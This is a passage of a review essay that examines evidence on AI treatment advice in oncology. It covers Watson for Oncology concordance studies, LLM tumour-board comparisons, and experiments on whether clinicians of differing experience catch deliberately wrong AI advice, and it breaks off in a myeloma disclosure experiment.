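In the hospital's test, two senior oncology trainees read each record, picked out the facts Watson needed and entered them by hand. Nobody checked whether the two would have entered the same case in the same way. Coiera suspected that the trainees had done the hard part and left Watson the easier task of matching a tidy list of features to a treatment. A less experienced doctor might enter the facts less well and get worse advice.

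He objected mainly to how the researchers compared Watson with the board. The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, and Watson gave its advice in 2016, by which time some treatments had changed. The researchers therefore asked the board for a second, blinded review, but only of the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson. Concordance could only stay the same or rise, because nobody asked whether the board had changed its mind about the other cases. Before the second review, concordance was 73%, a figure IBM had published in 2016.

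The study also counted a case as concordant if the board's choice appeared anywhere among Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" options. Coiera pointed out that the paper does not give the length of the "for consideration" list, and a long enough list will include almost any choice. In the first comparison, the board's choice was among Watson's recommended treatments in 46% of cases.

The criticism is sound, but 46% is probably too harsh a figure, because it compares Watson's 2016 advice with some decisions that the board later changed. Wu and colleagues report that, after the second review, the board's choice was "recommended" in 62% of cases and "for consideration" in another 31%. The one-sided review may not have mattered much either. If the board would have moved away from Watson in 5% of the cases where they had agreed, total agreement would drop from 93% to about 89%. The definition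 of agreement makes a much larger difference, and not only at Manipal. In a later study of 65 patients with stomach cancer at Gil Medical Center, *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), agreement was 87.7% if "for consideration" counted and 41.5% if it did not.

### Agreement and correctness

Even a perfectly conducted concordance study would not show whether the advice was good. Tupasela and Di Nucci set out four possibilities. In the two described earlier, Watson and the doctors disagree, and either Watson's advice or the doctors' is right. Both disagreements lower concordance by the same amount, although the platform was built for cases in which its advice is better than the doctors'. In the other two, they agree either on the best treatment, which teaches the doctors nothing new, or on a poor one, which makes the doctors feel falsely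 secure and the developers think the software works.

Concordance is not the same as accuracy, but it can still set limits on how often a platform is right. Suppose every patient has exactly one right treatment and the specialists choose it 90% of the time. If the platform agrees with them in 93% of cases, it must be right in at least 83%, even if all of the specialists' mistakes fall among the cases where they agree. If it agrees in only 49%, it can be right in at most 59%, which is the 49% where they agree plus the 10% where the specialists were wrong. So concordance is informative when the specialists are known to be good and only one answer is acceptable.

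Cancer care often has several acceptable answers. A platform that always proposed a reasonable alternative to S-1 could have 49% concordance and no errors. When more than one answer is acceptable, the lower limit still holds, provided the specialists' choices were acceptable, but the upper limit does not. High concordance with a good tumour board is therefore stronger evidence that a platform's advice is good than low concordance is that its advice is bad.

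A doctor without a tumour board might want exactly the advice a good board would have given, so Tupasela and Di Nucci are also a little too quick to say that agreement on the best treatment adds nothing, though they are right about the specialists in the Manipal study. Stephanie Bernik, a New York cancer surgeon, told Medical Xpress (2016) that Watson was probably very good for physicians who do not work in a group. Somashekhar and colleagues likewise concluded that it might help centres with few breast cancer experts. Coiera replied that the study had no data on how the advice affects doctors' decisions, or how those decisions affect patients. He was right about the evidence, since the study never gave the advice to the kind of doctor Watson was supposed to help.

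### A blinded panel in Bangkok

Suwanvecho and colleagues set up a blinded panel at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok that could distinguish between these possibilities, at least where Watson's recommendations differed from the doctors' choices. Research staff paired treatments given in 2017 and 2018 for breast, lung, colon or rectal cancer with Watson's recommended options. The doctors had chosen the treatments without seeing Watson's advice, and the panel members worked at the same hospital.

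| Result | Pairs (of 313) |
|---|---|
| Identical treatments, which the panel did not review | 166 |
| Different treatments, both acceptable | 53 |
| Only the doctors' treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

Strict concordance would have been 53%. If the identical treatments were all acceptable, then Watson's options were acceptable in 76% of pairs and the doctors' in 85%. Watson therefore looked much worse by concordance than by the panel's judgments, mainly because in 53 pairs the treatments differed but both were reasonable. In these pairs, the panel preferred Watson's option 18 times and the doctors' 14 times, and had no preference in the rest. For one patient with stage IV lung cancer, it judged Watson's osimertinib more effective than the doctors' gefitinib.

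In 66 cases, only one of the two treatments was acceptable, and in 47 of them it was the doctors'. Doctors who switched to Watson's advice whenever it differed from their own would have made the treatment worse more often than better, but those who ignored it entirely would have missed 19 chances to replace an unacceptable treatment with an acceptable one. The gap was widest in lung cancer, where only the doctors' treatment was acceptable in 19 cases and only Watson's in 4.

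The panel could not detect mistakes that the doctors and Watson shared, because it never saw the 166 identical treatments, some of which may well have been poor. It reviewed the pairs in 2019, when some of the treatments from 2017 and 2018 were out of date. In one case of rectal cancer, it rejected both options for that reason. If the doctors and Watson had chosen the same outdated treatment, that would have counted as a success.

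The panel was not neutral either. It defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's practices, which favoured the hospital's doctors. It also considered cost. Other choices favoured Watson. The study included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand, and it counted a match with any of Watson's recommended treatments as identical. IBM paid for the study. The study is still a much better test than a plain concordance study, because it allowed for the doctors being wrong.

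A panel is a fair standard when its members are up to date, do not know the source of the advice, did not make the decisions they are judging, and can accept more than one answer. Even then, it can only measure a platform against what experts currently believe. That is usually enough to catch a dangerous drug combination, but it is a weaker test where experts disagree, as they often do about frail patients and late-stage disease.

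### How researchers test LLM recommendations

Researchers have mostly tested LLMs as they tested Watson, by measuring agreement with specialists. Wu and colleagues found 15 such studies up to February 2025, the largest with 171 patients and several with only 10. Agreement for ChatGPT-3.5 in breast cancer ranged from 16% to 83%. Newer models do better, and the tests have generally improved.

Some tests compare the model's answer with a guideline. This is reasonable because *CancerGUIDE* (2025) cites several studies in which patients whose treatment followed guidelines lived longer. Guidelines also let researchers write many test questions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports 845 questions based on NCCN guidelines that none of the tested models answered correctly. Two oncologists checked 80 of the official answers and found too few errors to explain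 the result. However, guidelines do not cover every patient. Wu and colleagues report that when a Dutch group compared Oncoguide, a decision-tree platform, with a tumour board in bowel cancer, 92% of the disagreements concerned patients for whom the guideline had no recommendation.

A tumour board does consider such patients, but its decisions mix evidence with local habit. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) measured agreement with the guidelines and with the board separately in 30 patients, so readers can at least see when a board has departed from the guideline.

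The most favourable recent comparison is *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, from September 2026. GPT-5.5 received written summaries of 86 patients with breast cancer and made eight decisions about each. It agreed with the tumour board on 90.8% of the 688 decisions, including every one about hormone therapy, radiotherapy and targeted drugs. It agreed in 83.7% of cases on whether to give chemotherapy before surgery, and most of the other disagreements concerned the type of operation. The 90.8% is an average over decisions, but a patient needs all eight to be right. The 63 disagreements could have affected anywhere from 17 to 63 of the 86 patients.

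*Precision oncology meets Generative AI* (August 2026) compares the advice of ChatGPT-5 and Qwen3 with a tumour board's for 99 patients with GIST, a rare tumour of the digestive tract. Two reviewers scored the agreement. ChatGPT-5 averaged 0.90 out of 1 and Qwen3 averaged 0.88, but they agreed with the board on every point in only 52.5% and 48.5% of cases, respectively.

Agreement also varies between models and with the material they receive. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (July 2026) found substantial agreement with the board for one widely used LLM and much less for another, which gave more cautious advice. In bowel cancer, *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (May 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 with access to guidelines agreed with a board more often than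 MedGemma, a medical model used without them. Because the model and the access to guidelines both differed, the study cannot show which of them mattered.

Blinded ratings come closer to an error rate than agreement does, because the raters can mark the specialists down too. In *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026), five oncologists scored 237 plans for correctness, safety and other qualities without knowing whether an AI model or an oncologist had written them. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* (June 2026), two blinded raters scored recommendations for 242 gynaecological cancers. They gave one of the two lowest scores out of five to only 5.0% of ChatGPT-5's recommendations, but that was about three and a half times the tumour board's rate of 1.4%. They gave the top score to 56.8% of the model's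 recommendations and 71.4% of the board's.

When the same study repeated its questions, ChatGPT-5 gave fully consistent advice in only 37.2% of cases. In the others, at least one clinically meaningful point changed, most often the choice of drug treatment. A doctor who asks once will not see this variation. It is also a serious problem for concordance figures, because a second run could agree with the board on different patients.

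Other researchers have tried to avoid treating the board's plan as the only right one. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) has a rating form on which reviewers record, whenever a model proposes something the board did not, whether it is a real treatment and whether it could still suit the patient. To evaluate MedGPT Clinical Explorer, the Chinese lung cancer platform, Wang and colleagues had 20 senior specialists from 15 institutions define a range of acceptable plans for each of 40 difficult cases and say when each plan would apply. Plans by 250 physicians scored 53 out of 100 without help and 66 with the platform. The score measures how many of the specialists' requirements a plan mentions, so a thorough plan can score well without being the best choice, but it correlated fairly well (0.67) with physicians' overall judgement of whether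 a plan was acceptable.

Defining a range for each case takes a lot of specialists' time, so the largest tests use software to mark the answers. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) marked models on 784 cases from one source and 157 from another. On the larger set, GPT-5.1 scored between 81 and 95 on the five measures, and the newer GPT-5.6-Luna scored higher on only two. Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower than GPT-5.1 on all five. The software's marks on treatment questions agreed with those of human experts about 83% of the time, so differences of a few points between models may partly reflect how the software marks answers.

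*OpenTumorBoard* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested 14 models on real tumour board discussions, including the patient's history and the questions that specialists asked. The best score for matching the board's conclusions was 2.78 out of 5. Testing on these discussions is probably closer to clinical work than testing on a summary, because whoever writes a summary has already decided which facts matter. Coiera had the same worry about the trainees who entered data for Watson.

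Prospective studies, which test a platform on patients as their cases come up, are still rare and small. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (August 2026), a tumour board discussed 17 patients as usual, then saw advice from two models small enough to run on the hospital's own computers. Gemma-3-12b's first choice of treatment matched the board's in 35% of cases, and gpt-oss-20b's in 41%. The board improved one plan after a model flagged a missing follow-up examination. This shows that advice with low concordance can still be useful, although one patient in 17 is weak evidence. Oxford University Hospitals has approval to pilot a larger system, TrustedMDT. The pilot will use anonymised past cases and then simulated meetings, according to MPost's *Oxford Pilots TrustedMDT* (2026).

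These studies usually end by calling for expert supervision. A 2026 article from ASCO AI in Oncology, titled *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making*, quotes one conclusion that specialist oversight is "mandatory" before a tumour board uses an LLM's advice. Supervision may be sensible, but comparing a model's answers with a board's cannot show whether a specialist would recognise the model's bad answers.

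### Patient outcomes

None of these LLM studies measured whether patients lived longer or suffered less. The research on Watson went slightly further by measuring how often its advice changed doctors' decisions. According to OncologyLive, the Manipal board saw Watson's advice on 1,000 patients with breast, lung or bowel cancer and changed its decision in 13.6% of cases, most often because Watson offered recent evidence for a newer treatment. Coiera had asked for this kind of information, but it doesn't show whether the changes helped patients. Shridar Ganesan, an oncologist at Rutgers Cancer Institute of New Jersey, told the magazine that it was "not clear those changes were actually for the better".

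Three studies in the review by Wu and colleagues, two in bowel cancer and one in stomach cancer, found longer survival among patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice. In the stomach cancer study, the one from Qingdao, these patients lived 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. After Tian and colleagues adjusted for stage and two other features of the tumour, the hazard ratio for death was 0.37 in favour of matching treatment.

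The choice of treatment probably does not explain all of this difference. About half of the patients whose treatment did not match Watson's advice had received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues describe as similar in effectiveness to the regimens Watson offered. A gap this large suggests that the two groups differed in other ways, perhaps in what they could afford or in how far the cancer had spread within each stage. The doctors had also treated every patient before anyone entered the cases into Watson, so the study cannot show what happens when a doctor follows Watson's advice.

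## Can less experienced oncologists tell good advice from bad?

When less experienced oncologists see a platform's advice, many change their treatment choices, and the new choices usually appear better. They may recognise good advice, or they may copy a platform that is right most of the time. Research in oncology has mostly measured whether doctors' choices improve, which does not show which explanation is correct. Researchers in other specialties, mainly those in which doctors read images, have deliberately given doctors wrong advice, and their results are less reassuring.

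### Improving without judging

Suppose an inexperienced doctor would choose the right treatment for 75% of patients, and a platform for 90%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each patient has one right treatment and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the platform's. The patients then divide as follows:

| | Platform right | Platform wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 67.5% | 7.5% |
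| Doctor wrong | 22.5% | 2.5% |

Always following the platform raises the doctor's accuracy from 75% to 90%, without the doctor having to judge any advice. A doctor who could always tell which of the two was right would reach 97.5%, erring only when both were wrong. Following the platform therefore adds 15 points, and perfect judgement would add another 7.5.

Imperfect judgement can easily do worse than obedience. Let *a* be the share of good advice that the doctor accepts when only the platform is right, and *r* the share of bad advice that the doctor rejects when only the doctor is right. The doctor's accuracy is then:

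0.675 + 0.225*a* + 0.075*r*

This exceeds 90% only if *r* is greater than 3 × (1 − *a*). A doctor who wrongly rejects 10% of the good advice has to catch more than 30% of the bad advice to do better than one who always follows the advice. A doctor who rejects more than a third of the good advice would do worse than one who always follows it, even if they caught every error.

An expert who is right for 92% of patients, however, would fall to 90% by always following the platform's advice. The expert could still gain from the platform, reaching up to 99.2% with perfect judgement, but only by following its advice selectively.

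All of these figures depend on the trainee's mistakes being unrelated to the platform's. A trainee who learned from the same guidelines as the platform will probably share some of its mistakes, which leaves fewer errors that good judgement could correct. If the trainee also got wrong every case that the platform got wrong, even perfect judgement could not raise accuracy above 90%.

### Oncologists outside their own field

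A study at the John Theurer Cancer Center in Hackensack, New Jersey, is the most direct evidence on qualified oncologists working outside their usual tumour types. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) used written cases of 88 postmenopausal women with breast cancer. The participants were three breast specialists, four oncologists who mainly treated other solid tumours and six who treated blood cancers. They chose treatments for some of these women, then saw Watson for Oncology's options and chose again. The screen also showed records from the company Cota, including what similar patients had received and how many were alive one and three years later.

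| Oncologists | Readings | Chose a "not recommended" treatment before seeing Watson | After | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 78 | 10.3% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Other solid tumours | 105 | 24.8% | 8.6% | 39.0% |
| Blood cancers | 234 | 24.4% | 3.0% | 39.3% |

The ten oncologists who did not specialize in breast cancer reduced the share of their choices that were "not recommended" from 24.5% to 4.7%. McNamara and colleagues concluded that the platform had improved these oncologists' decisions.

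The study judged doctors' choices by Watson's own categories, including "not recommended", so a doctor who copied Watson's first option every time would have had a perfect score. After seeing Watson's advice, the blood cancer specialists chose "not recommended" treatments in 3.0% of readings, compared with 11.5% for the breast specialists. It seems much more likely that the blood cancer specialists deferred to Watson more often than that they had become better at treating breast cancer than the breast specialists.

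The breast specialists kept to their own judgement when they strongly disagreed with Watson. In seven of the 88 cases, at least two of the three rejected Watson's advice, and seeing it did not change their minds. For an 85-year-old patient with stage III, hormone-sensitive cancer in five lymph nodes, Watson recommended hormone therapy, but all three specialists chose chemotherapy. For a 77-year-old woman with a small stage I tumour, Watson recommended chemotherapy, but two specialists chose hormone therapy. The oncologists at the centre had already noticed in pilot testing that Watson recommended more aggressive treatment for older women than they did.

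Those seven cases would have been a good test of judgement. If the specialists were right about them, a blood cancer doctor who switched to Watson's option chose a worse treatment, and the study counted the switch as an improvement. McNamara and colleagues report the other oncologists' choices only across all cases, so readers can't tell how many made that switch.

Even so, the advice probably helped on average. In the larger set of 223 readings by the breast specialists, 87.9% of their unaided choices were options that Watson rated acceptable, so a doctor outside that group who moved towards Watson's advice usually moved towards the specialists' choices too. The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because the doctors changed about 133 decisions but the number of "not recommended" choices fell by only 67. Many of the other changes must have been between treatments that Watson already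 rated acceptable, and it is unclear whether those changes would have helped patients.

Other features of the study make the benefit look larger than it might be in a clinic. The doctors could not look things up as they normally would before making their first choice, and some of the paper's authors worked for IBM or Cota. One of the breast specialists had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, which trained Watson, and chose Watson's "recommended" treatments more often than her colleagues (84% against 75%), though this difference could be due to chance. In 17 of the 88 cases, Watson marked the treatment that similar American patients had most often received as "not recommended". McNamara and colleagues took this as evidence that doctors need decision support, but it could equally mean that Watson's preferences were unusual.

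### Junior and senior oncologists in China

The oncology evidence on junior doctors comes mainly from China. In *Artificial intelligence treatment decision support for complex breast cancer among oncologists*, Xu, Sepulveda and colleagues (2019) compared Watson's advice with the choices of three fellows (doctors in specialist training), four attending physicians and three chief physicians. The 1,977 patients had breast cancer that had spread or was likely to return. The fellows' choices matched Watson's advice in 68% of cases, the chief physicians' in 54% and the attending physicians' in 49%.

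The fellows agreed with Watson more than their seniors did, but this does not show that they were better doctors. They followed NCCN guidelines slightly less often than their seniors, in 93% of cases compared with 96% to 98%. Watson followed the guidelines in 82% of cases, and the oncologists as a group did in 96%. The fellows may have shared some of Watson's mistakes, which would make those mistakes hard for them to notice. This evidence is weak, since doctors can also agree with Watson for good reasons. Some of Xu's team had IBM affiliations, according to The Hospitalist.

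In a second paper, *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support System on Treatment Decisions* (Xu, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2020), ten oncologists saw the software's options for 1,977 such patients and changed their treatment decisions for only 105 (5%). If they disagreed with the software as often as in the first paper, they changed their minds in at most one disagreement in eight. Their adherence to the guidelines rose by half a percentage point. Years of experience had no detectable effect on whether a doctor changed a decision.

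The contrast with Hackensack, where outsiders changed 39% of their decisions, suggests that familiarity with the disease matters more than seniority. The Chinese doctors, including the fellows, presumably treated breast cancer regularly. Their reluctance to change decisions was also reasonable if Watson followed the guidelines less often than they did. But doctors who ignored the software would have produced much the same figures, and the study may have included too few fellows to detect a moderate effect of experience.

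Han, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists of different experience*, examined disagreements more closely. They recruited nine junior, nine middle-ranking and nine senior doctors from ten hospitals in Anhui province. The doctors decided on treatment after surgery for 531 women with early breast cancer, read a report from a platform built by the Chinese Society of Clinical Oncology, and decided again. In a matched sample of disagreements with the platform, junior doctors kept their first decision in 35.8% of cases, middle-ranking doctors in 44.2% and senior doctors in 41.8%. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The type of hospital mattered more, as doctors in provincial hospitals kept their decision in 52.1% of cases, compared with about 35% in city and county hospitals.

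Han and colleagues call this "decision stability", treat it as a sign of mature expertise, and multiply doctors' other scores by it. Junior doctors in county hospitals had the highest raw score for following the society's guidelines, at 85.6%, but the lowest score after this adjustment, at 31.4%.

The adjustment penalises doctors for accepting good advice. A panel of three guideline experts judged that the platform's first-choice advice followed the guidelines in 97.5% of cases, compared with 80.0% for the doctors, so the platform's advice must have followed the guidelines in at least seven out of eight disagreements. A doctor who held firm in one of these was usually keeping a choice that departed from the guidelines, which is not a sign of expertise by the study's own standard. That standard also favours the platform, because its makers built it on the same society's guidelines, and two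 of the three experts had helped to write them.

The study's most useful finding may be that in 277 of the 1,265 disagreements (22%), the doctor had misjudged whether his or her own decision matched the platform's. A doctor who does not notice a disagreement has no reason to examine the advice. Such misjudgments accounted for 28% of disagreements among junior doctors and 20% among senior ones. Rank explains only part of this, because among junior doctors the share was 37% in provincial hospitals and 9% in county hospitals.

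In another 10% of disagreements, the doctor had misread or overlooked something in the record. One doctor missed that a woman's cancer had reached a lymph node and did not recommend chemotherapy. After reading the platform's report, the doctor rechecked the record, found the affected node and added chemotherapy.

### Radiotherapy doses

Oncologists also have to decide how much treatment to give, such as the dose of radiation. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) studied this decision at two US centres in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*. Specialists and residents assessed patients who were partway through radiotherapy and chose the dose for the remaining sessions. They then saw the dose recommended by software called ARCliDS, along with its estimates of tumour control and side effects, and chose again. Nine doctors assessed eight patients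 with lung cancer, and eight doctors assessed nine patients with liver cancer.

The doctors adjusted 57% of their lung decisions and 47% of their liver decisions, mostly towards the software's dose. They tended to make larger changes when their first choice was further from the recommendation, and they moved closer to it when they said they trusted that particular recommendation. Some clearly used their own judgment. One doctor changed none of the lung doses, explaining that several major trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose. The same doctor followed the software in liver cancer, cutting one patient's dose from 7 to 4 units per session when it recommended 4.2. Another doctor gave the software the highest trust rating on every lung patient but changed none of the doses.

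Nobody can say whether any of these changes were right, because it is unknown how the patients would have fared on a different dose. Niraula and colleagues therefore scored each decision using the software's own predictions of tumour control and side effects. Even on that favourable measure, the changes made little difference, and for lung cancer the average score rose slightly while the median fell. The doctors agreed with one another more after seeing the advice, but they would also have done so if the software had led them all towards the same mistake.

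The researchers reported no evidence of over-reliance, but they had not deliberately included any wrong recommendations and left experiments with faulty advice to future work. They also chose not to compare residents with specialists because the study had so few doctors.

### The missing experiment

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given oncologists deliberately wrong treatment advice and compared how doctors with different levels of experience handled it. An experiment on myeloma did examine whether information about a model's development and testing helps doctors judge it. In *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (2026), cancer subspecialists gave AI plans consistently high ratings, while a broader group of clinicians gave more varied ones. But the subspecialists rated cases from their own fields and the others rated a more mixed set, so the difference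 is weak evidence of which group judges better.

Specialists in a group can resist a platform's advice. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, one of the two models' recommendations differed from the board's in seven of the 17 cases on whether treatment should aim at cure or comfort. The board had already made its decisions, and it kept all but one of its plans. A trainee who is alone in a clinic and has not yet recorded a decision is in a much weaker position to resist.

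Studies in other fields show how to build the missing experiment. In a study of emergency care, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), each participant received nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones from a simulated system. The researchers wanted enough errors to detect over-reliance but not so many that people stopped trusting the system. To make the errors believable, they placed them in borderline cases. For a study of sepsis, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), five experts scored every possible treatment for each case before any of the 228 physicians took part. This method suits oncology, where several treatments may be acceptable. Such cases are hard, however, and physicians in the sepsis study who worked without AI chose the best option only 47.1% of the time.

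Two further experiments suggest that doctors and nurses often follow bad treatment advice. DHInsights describes a July 2026 study in PLOS Digital Health in which medical professionals judged a treatment for an invented disease. An AI system had wrongly labelled patients as more or less sensitive to the treatment, and the participants tended to believe the labels even when the results they saw contradicted them. No participant could have had experience with the disease, so the study perhaps shows how doctors judge advice when they work far outside their field.

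The other experiment, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave short primary care cases to participants who were mostly nurses. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although on average they trusted these less than the correct ones, so they seem to have accepted some of them despite having doubts.

### Wrong advice in other specialties

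Most experiments that compare doctors by experience level come from specialties in which doctors read images. Reading an image differs from choosing a cancer treatment because an image usually has a right answer and the reader can look at it again in seconds.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, appraised nine main studies, including a well-known 2023 mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

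| Radiologists | Correct rating when the advice was right | Correct rating when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct advice, the three groups performed almost equally well. With wrong advice, the less experienced radiologists did worse than the very experienced ones, who still got more than half of the ratings wrong. Had the researchers given only correct advice, they might have concluded that AI had closed the gap between beginners and experts. These figures compare mammograms with right and wrong advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done without advice. Sánchez treats evidence from simulated readings like this as suggestive, not as proof.

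A breast-imaging simulation comes closer to an oncologist's work, because the participants read written reports and decided what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (October 2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer that was right for some residents and wrong for others. The ten early residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and in 45.3% when it was wrong. The ten advanced residents' results hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. The drop among early residents was steepest in the cases of cancer, from 92.0% to 48.0%, and in practice such errors would mean delayed biopsies and missed cancers.

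On a five-point scale, the early residents typically rated their confidence in the right estimates as 4 and in the wrong ones as 3, while the advanced residents gave ratings of 5 and 1. Like the nurses in the primary care experiment, the early residents apparently noticed that something was wrong but lacked the knowledge to overrule the advice.

The study probably overstates how much experience protects against wrong advice. The advanced residents were almost unaffected by the wrong estimates, but these were off by between 33 and 80 percentage points, and subtler errors would be harder to catch. The study also does not show whether seniority or knowledge of the disease protected these residents, because all of them had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

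Smaller studies of other images had similar results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI flagged a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced doctors called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among moderately experienced doctors it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced doctors it stayed at 63.3%.

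### Who rejects advice, and who is right to

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, October 2026), three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed 100 images of the eardrum. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images again with an AI system's answers in view. The AI was right about the main diagnosis in 95 of the 100 images, so the study makes it possible to look at good and bad advice together.

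When the AI's answer differed from their original diagnosis, professors accepted it in 65.8% of cases, senior residents in 84.0% and junior residents in 79.7%. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was correct less than half the time (42.3% for professors, 46.7% for senior residents and 16.7% for junior residents).

Everyone looks like a poor judge by those percentages, largely because the AI was so rarely wrong. It is fairer to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, which can be done roughly from the published counts. The last two columns below cover only the cases in which the AI's answer differed from the doctor's original diagnosis.

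| Doctors | Correct alone | Correct with AI | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 48 of 63 (76%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 152 of 168 (90%) | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 179 of 219 (82%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

(The fourth column assumes that whenever a doctor rejected the AI's answer and was wrong, the AI was right. In a few cases both may have been wrong.)

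The professors were the best at catching the AI's errors but the worst at accepting its help. The junior residents gained the most, more than 32 points, but caught only about half of the errors they could have. The senior residents best balanced catching errors with accepting help, and they had the highest final score. No group, including the professors, matched the AI's own 95%, so every group would have scored higher by always following its advice, as in the worked example.

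This breakdown rests on small numbers, because the AI was wrong about only five images. The doctors also spent a median of three seconds on each image, and some changes were unrelated to the AI. Of the 46 correct diagnoses that became incorrect, 33 had already matched the AI's answer, so those doctors had presumably read the image differently the second time.

Experience does not always protect against bad advice. Niraula and colleagues summarise several earlier studies with mixed results. In a skin cancer study, the least experienced clinicians gained most from good AI support, but faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience. In a colonoscopy study, non-experts gained more than experts, who were worse at telling good advice from bad. A chest X-ray study found no link between experience and accuracy with AI. Experienced doctors have more knowledge to draw on when challenging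 advice, but they are also more confident in their own mistakes.

### Two readings of the evidence

The evidence suggests that the least experienced oncologists have the most to gain from platforms but also catch the fewest errors. Their potential gain is a reason to give them platforms first, but the errors they miss are a reason not to let them use one unsupervised. Which matters more depends on how often the platform is wrong and for whom.

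In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6. For all participants together, students included, correct feedback added 13.4 points and wrong feedback took away 4.8. If those effects held generally, then by a rough calculation students would gain on average from any tool that was right more than about 42% of the time, compared with about 26% for the whole group. Wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy twice as much as the whole group's, but a reasonably accurate tool would still have left them better off.

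A platform's advice probably improves cancer treatment on average too, at least where the platform follows good guidelines and the doctor is out of practice with the disease. But a platform's errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of patients, which an average can hide. Watson's disputed recommendations at Hackensack were mostly for women in their sixties or older, and Predict overestimated survival in a group of older women. A clinic could improve its overall results while repeatedly giving the wrong treatment to the same kind of patient, such as the 78-year-old with heart failure. An inexperienced doctor who has learned that the platform is nearly always right has little reason to question its advice for that patient.

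The evidence on wrong advice comes mainly from trainees, so it is less informative about qualified oncologists covering an unfamiliar tumour type. At Hackensack, these oncologists changed their decisions about six times as often as the breast specialists did. Deliberately including a few wrong recommendations among the cases would have shown whether they could also tell which advice to reject.

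## Does showing how a model was built and tested help clinicians judge it?

Tupasela and Di Nucci expected doctors to judge Watson's advice better once IBM disclosed how the software ranked studies. If secrecy were the main obstacle, doctors who learned how a model was built and tested would follow it where it was probably reliable and hesitate elsewhere. An experiment tested this with invented patients who had myeloma, a blood cancer. Disclosure changed the doctors' confidence but hardly changed their choice of treatment in the case where it should have mattered most.

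### The myeloma experiment

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, point out that new myeloma drugs have arrived faster than trials can test them in every kind of patient. About 40% of patients in registries would not have qualified for the trials that supported the drugs. Their doctors have to extrapolate from the trial results, and a model trained on ordinary medical records might help them.

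Between January and April 2023, the researchers recruited 32 physicians from two academic institutions. Sixteen were residents in internal medicine, 13 were fellows training in blood diseases and cancer, and three were attendings, who have finished their training. On a five-point scale, the physicians' average comfort rating was 3.5 for reading a trial's survival results and 2.2 for machine learning.

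Each of the 12 cases described a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed myeloma. The cases differed in how active he was, whether he had kidney disease or chronic lung disease, and whether the genetics of his cancer put him at high risk. Physicians chose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue", and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They then received more information about the same case and chose again.

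Participants first saw an invented randomised trial in which the red treatment controlled the cancer for longer than the blue one and had similar side effects. A banner stated whether the patient would have qualified for the trial. Next they saw a model's predictions for him, which the researchers had generated from a formula. The third step showed whether the model had been trained on patients like him and how accurate it had been on patients from other hospitals. In three of the cases, a fourth step reported whether the model could reproduce the trial's result.

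### Choices and confidence after disclosure

In three of the cases, the man had high-risk genetics and no lung disease, and the model predicted no survival benefit from red, which contradicted the trial. The cases differ in whether the trial and the model applied to him.

| | Case C | Case G | Case K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have qualified for the trial | Yes | No | No |
| Model had trained on similar patients | Yes | Yes | No |
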